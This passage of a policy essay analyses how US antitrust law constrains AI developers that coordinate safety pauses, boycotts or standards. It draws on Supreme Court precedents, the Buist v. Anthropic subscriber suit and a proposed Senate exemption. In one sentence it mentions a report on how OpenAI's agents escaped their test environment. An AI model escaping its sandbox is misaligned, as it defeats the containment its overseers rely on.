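A company may also have good reasons to wait. Its lawyers might advise against promising to "shut down" a model until the signatories have agreed on what that means, especially when the Federal Trade Commission could treat a false promise as deception. A company that declines for this reason may be taking the promise more seriously than one that signs without asking for a definition.

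Small agreements can also grow. The Frontier Model Forum has gone from four members to six, and the White House commitments of 2023 went from seven companies to sixteen. The companies that joined later gave up little, so these cases are weaker evidence about whether an agreement to delay releases would also spread.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a more encouraging example because it required countries to give up chemicals that their industries used. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. One reason is that the treaty restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join, so they risked losing suppliers and customers. Neither the accord nor the Paris call has a similar restriction. Governments can write one into a treaty, but competing companies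 would first have to check whether antitrust law allowed them to agree not to trade with Meta.

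## What antitrust law lets a consortium do to companies outside it

In the United States, antitrust law probably would not let a consortium's members refuse to deal with companies outside it. Refusing to deal is one of the few private measures that has made non-members follow rules, as the film studios' control of cinemas showed, but courts have been especially hostile to it. Every strong measure a consortium might use has the same problem. Losing computing power, customers or a safety certificate will push a developer to join only if the loss makes it hard to compete, and that harm would be the basis for an antitrust suit.

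### Two ways of judging an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, which courts read as covering only unreasonable restraints. It applies only when separate parties agree, so a company can usually do alone what it could not arrange with its rivals. OpenAI did not breach section 1 by pausing its own training after the Hugging Face break-in. If it had paused in return for Google's promise to do the same, a court could have reviewed that agreement under section 1.

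Some agreements are automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies made such an agreement, but the court will not consider whether they had good reasons for it.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against their harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by making products worse or more expensive. The companies can then show that it also helps competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Companies win many of these cases, so the outcome depends heavily on which test the court uses.

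Losing an antitrust suit is expensive because private plaintiffs can collect three times their damages. Suppose an illegal pause in AI development cost 10 million subscribers $5 a month each for six months. Their loss would be $300 million and the award $900 million, and any one of the companies that agreed to the pause could have to pay all of it.

### What the Supreme Court has decided

The closest case to a boycott of a careless AI developer is a boycott by dress manufacturers that the Supreme Court ruled on in 1941. American law did not protect dress designs in the 1930s, and some manufacturers sold cheap copies of new ones. Members of the Fashion Originators' Guild refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. The Guild inspected shops and ran its own tribunals, and about 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, many because they feared losing their supplies. The Court upheld a Federal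 Trade Commission order against the boycott. The Guild argued that it was protecting designers from an unfair practice, but the Court said that even if copying were illegal, competitors could not band together to punish it this way. AI developers who cut off a reckless rival would be making much the same argument as the Guild.

*Radiant Burners* (1961) concerned the American Gas Association, which tested gas appliances for safety and gave a seal to those it approved. The association twice refused its seal to a burner made by a small company, Radiant. Radiant alleged that the tests were arbitrary, that its competitors took part in them, and that gas companies belonging to the association would not supply gas for burners without the seal. Lower courts dismissed the case because Radiant had not shown harm to the general public. The Supreme Court revived it, holding that a boycott can be illegal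 even if its only victim is one small business. The Court did not decide whether Radiant's allegations were true.

Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but traded through private telephone lines to firms that did. The Exchange ordered its members to disconnect him and would not tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the court said this would have been automatically illegal if an ordinary group of businesses had done it. The Exchange had a better defence because federal law required it to police its members, but that duty did not excuse cutting Silver off without notice, an explanation or a hearing. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no such legal duty, so it would have a weaker defence than the Exchange, however fair its hearings were.

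*National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) is the largest obstacle to a joint slowdown. The society restrained its own members, not a company outside it. Its code of ethics stopped engineers from discussing prices with customers who had not yet chosen an engineer, so customers could not compare bids. The society argued that price competition would encourage cheap and dangerous buildings. The court held that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Supporters of an AI slowdown make a very similar argument, that competition makes developers rush.

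The Supreme Court was more sympathetic to technical standards in *Allied Tube* (1988), but not to how one company had influenced a vote on them. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many governments adopt. In 1980 it considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Allied Tube and other makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic conduit maker sued Allied Tube, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which was then tripled under antitrust law. The Court let the verdict stand. It accepted that private standards can help competition, provided that fair procedures prevent companies with a stake in the result from biasing the standards.

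*North Carolina Dental Examiners* (2015) concerned a state dental board on which practising dentists held six of the eight seats. When salons and shopping-centre kiosks began offering cheap teeth whitening, the board sent at least 47 letters telling providers to stop. It also suggested that shopping centres consider expelling the kiosks. The board claimed a state agency's immunity from antitrust law. The court held that a board controlled by competitors has that immunity only if the state actively supervises it.

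This ruling concerned a state, but the Supreme Court had already held in 1940 that informal approval from federal officials does not protect companies either. In that case, oil companies had argued that the government knew about their price-fixing. President Trump's signature on the White House accord would therefore not protect its six signatories if they used their meetings to agree on release dates.

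### Four measures, from safest to riskiest

The table applies these decisions to four things an AI consortium might do. No court has ruled on any of the four, so the ranking is an estimate.

| Legal risk | Measure | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Share incident reports | Official guidance on sharing warnings about cyberattacks |
| Low to moderate | Publish a test standard | *Allied Tube* |
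| High | Agree to pause training | *Professional Engineers* |
| Highest | Ask cloud companies to refuse a non-member | *Fashion Originators' Guild* |

Sharing incident reports carries the least antitrust risk because it need not limit what anybody sells. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that well-designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The same reasoning should cover a report on how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. But if OpenAI added that it was delaying its next model until March, Google would learn that it could delay too, so these reports should leave out release dates and training budgets.

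A consortium could probably also share some reports only with its members. In 1985 the Supreme Court considered a cooperative of office-supply shops that had expelled one of its members. The shop could still buy from the cooperative but no longer got a share of its profits. The court refused to call the expulsion automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Limiting early warnings about attacks to members would usually pass that test, though withholding a warning that an outside developer needed to keep its product working might not.

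Publishing a test standard is also fairly safe if companies remain free to ignore it, but the companies that write it may design it to suit themselves. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when its competitors' models clear it. Suppose the Standards Authority required every developer to be able to shut off its model remotely. Developers of open-weight models could not comply, and might argue, as the plastic conduit maker did, that their competitors had written the rule to exclude them. Inviting those developers to help write the standard, publishing the reasons for it and allowing appeals would all reduce the risk. The risk would rise sharply if members also agreed to buy only certified models, because the arrangement would then look much more like the one in *Radiant Burners*.

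A pause in training directly limits what companies produce. Holland & Knight distinguishes an agreement to slow down together from one to fund joint safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is legally much safer, but it would not give Anthropic the assurance about its rivals' speed that Amodei wants.

The companies' best defence would be that safety is part of a product's quality. For example, three developers might discover that all their models leak hospital records and agree to hold back new versions for two weeks while they test a repair together. Hospitals would get a better product, and the delay would serve a joint project. A court might then apply the rule of reason, and the companies might win. A general limit on capability, like the one OpenAI's Pachocki suggested, would be much harder to defend because it would serve no joint project and have no obvious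 end date.

Asking cloud companies to refuse a non-member is even riskier. It combines an agreement among competitors with pressure on suppliers, as in the dress and gas cases. It would also have an obvious victim with a strong reason to sue, since a start-up that lost its computing power could lose its whole business. A pause would instead do a little harm to each of millions of customers.

Under the 1985 decision, the companies could argue that the cloud companies taking part do not control anything the target needs. This is more likely to be true if the target is Meta than if it is a start-up that rents all its computers, but a boycott would also put less pressure on Meta. The defence is therefore of little use, because the boycotts most likely to work are also the most likely to be illegal.

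Antitrust law gives a cloud company acting alone much more freedom than a consortium. Amazon could on its own require anyone training a very large model on its computers to pass an outside audit first, and an insurer could charge more to developers that failed one. A consortium can therefore publish a standard and leave each cloud company or insurer to decide whether to use it.

It would be difficult to prove that the decision was independent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum, build their own models and sell cloud computing. According to aicentral, Microsoft also owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. If all three refused to serve the same start-up a week after a Forum meeting, a judge would want to know what they had discussed there.

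### The argument over a waiver

Amodei raised the antitrust problem when he proposed that developers coordinate their pace. He wrote that the government need not join these discussions but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, then said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Lehane compared the companies' work together to airlines helping one another with safety.

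Amodei and OpenAI may both be right, because they could mean different things by safety work. OpenAI probably doesn't need an antitrust waiver to compare tests with Google, but an agreement to slow down could well need one. Similarly, airlines can share reports of engine failures without a waiver, but they could not agree to fly fewer planes.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought AI companies were asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors, and called this "moat digging". Cohere similarly accused the large developers of wanting a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) went further and called the request a ruse.

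Officials from the previous administration were sceptical too. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said AI companies could make safe products without coordinating, and that the law already allowed legitimate collaboration on safety. This is a good answer on sharing and testing, but not on a joint slowdown.

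Stanley Woodward, the current head of the antitrust division, was more welcoming. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that in mid-September he offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, but said nobody had asked for one. By early October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than permission for "certain kinds of safety conversations".

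### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions worth less. They seek triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

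The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and his rivals' supportive replies were acceptances. They also argue that his request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows they intended to go ahead anyway. They do not claim that the safety worries are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they may not need to, because sincere concern about the dangers of competition is not a defence.

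The subscribers would probably have the most trouble proving that the companies made an agreement. Several executives can support the same idea without promising one another anything, and Amodei's essay set no specific limit. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost, and it would be hard to estimate their losses from a slowdown that the companies had discussed for less than a week. But a later agreement with dates and limits, which a consortium would need, could give these or other plaintiffs much better evidence.

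There appears to have been no ruling or settlement by early December, so the case is probably still at an early stage. Several developers have promised to pause if their rivals do. The lawsuit treats public statements of this kind as offers to collude, so a cautious lawyer might already advise a chief executive to say nothing about pausing.

Meta and Microsoft are not defendants. Constantin (2026) noted in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that neither had publicly accepted Amodei's proposal. Zuckerberg's case for competition closely resembles the plaintiffs'. Antitrust law therefore gives a reluctant developer another reason to stay out of the consortium. In the worked example with lost business, a developer already gave up 8 by joining, and the risk of a lawsuit would add to that loss.

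### What antitrust experts told the Chamber of Commerce

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown for safety needed special protection. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted government guidance. The Chamber did not name the experts or count their answers, so the results are better evidence of the range of professional opinion than of how common each view is.

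Several commentators thought ordinary antitrust rules could separate real safety work from collusion. One suggested that a standards body might solve much of the problem under existing law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competitors. A third opposed an antitrust exemption, arguing that frontier developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and wanted the government to regulate them before harm occurred.

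Experts disagreed most sharply about whether a court may count safety as a benefit at all. One argued that *Professional Engineers* may rule this out, and that antitrust officials lack the expertise to weigh lost competition against a lower risk of disaster. The expert added that if officials could do so for AI, other industries would ask them to excuse collusion for other worthy causes. The point about expertise seems right, but it suggests that somebody else should decide whether a slowdown is worthwhile, not that a slowdown would be a mistake. The same expert preferred guidance to an exemption because officials can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

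### Guidance, letters and exemptions

AI companies have four main ways to reduce their legal risk, and these differ in what they protect.

| Remedy | What it could protect | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Sharing technical warnings and testing together | Everyone, to private and state lawsuits |
| Review letter | One plan described in advance | The same, plus anything outside the plan |
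| 2004 law on standards bodies | The organisation that writes a standard | The companies that belong to it |
| Exemption proposed in July 2026 | Sharing, and joint delays after notice | Companies that cannot prove their good faith |

Guidance would be the quickest thing to improve. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of Biden's term, and the Justice Department and FTC asked for ideas for new guidance in February 2026. The agencies were still working on it in July. Woodward has said the administration is also considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI. An update could specify which incident details developers may exchange, but it would be much less likely to allow a slowdown.

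A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. The Standards Authority's founders could describe their testing rules, their membership criteria and how a rejected developer could appeal. The department would then say whether it currently intended to sue. It could still sue later, and the letter would not cover a pause the founders had not described.

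Neither guidance nor a letter can stop private lawsuits, though judges may find the government's opinion persuasive. If Amodei's "narrow waiver" means a promise by officials not to sue, the subscribers could still sue Anthropic, and only Congress can remove that risk.

Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk for some standards bodies. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to use the rule of reason when judging these bodies' work on standards, including product certification based on those standards. A body that notifies the government in time pays only actual damages if it loses, rather than triple damages. In the earlier example, that would cut a $900 million award to $300 million.

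The law protects a standards body only if it is open to interested parties, balances their interests, decides by consensus and allows appeals. A closed body of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to qualify, which gives the Standards Authority a legal reason to admit smaller and open-weight developers. The protection covers only the organisation itself, so it would not have helped Allied Tube, a company that misused another organisation's standards process.

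The broadest remedy under discussion is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in July. The bill would let companies share information about serious AI risks, including theft by foreign rivals, help with weapons and loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI. They would first have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict, but would not have to wait for approval.

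To use the exemption as a defence in court, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was essentially their only purpose. The attorney general could still seek a court order against a delay likely to increase security risks overall, for instance by letting a Chinese developer take the lead. The exemption could cover the two-week delay over leaked hospital records only if the leak also created one of the bill's listed risks, such as serious disruption to hospitals. It would fit Pachocki's limits poorly, because companies would have to name a specific risk and his limits are meant for unforeseen ones.

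The bill is unclear about boycotts. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists them among the things that would stay illegal, but the bill itself excludes them only from the clause on sharing information. The clause on joint delays covers agreements to limit the "development" or "training" of AI, without requiring that the AI belong to the companies making the agreement. Developers and cloud companies could argue that cutting off a dangerous rival was a protected way of limiting its training. A court might well reject this argument, but Congress could prevent it by applying the exclusion to both clauses.

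Google endorsed the bill. In September, someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. By early November, the House had passed its version but the Senate had not begun debating its own, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It is unclear whether the final text will include the AI exemption. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share warnings about cyberattacks will also expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

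Lawmakers could use a statute, rather than a private boycott, to deny computing power to a developer that refuses safety checks. Under Mark Thomas's proposed register of approved models, the law would require every cloud company to turn away unlisted models.
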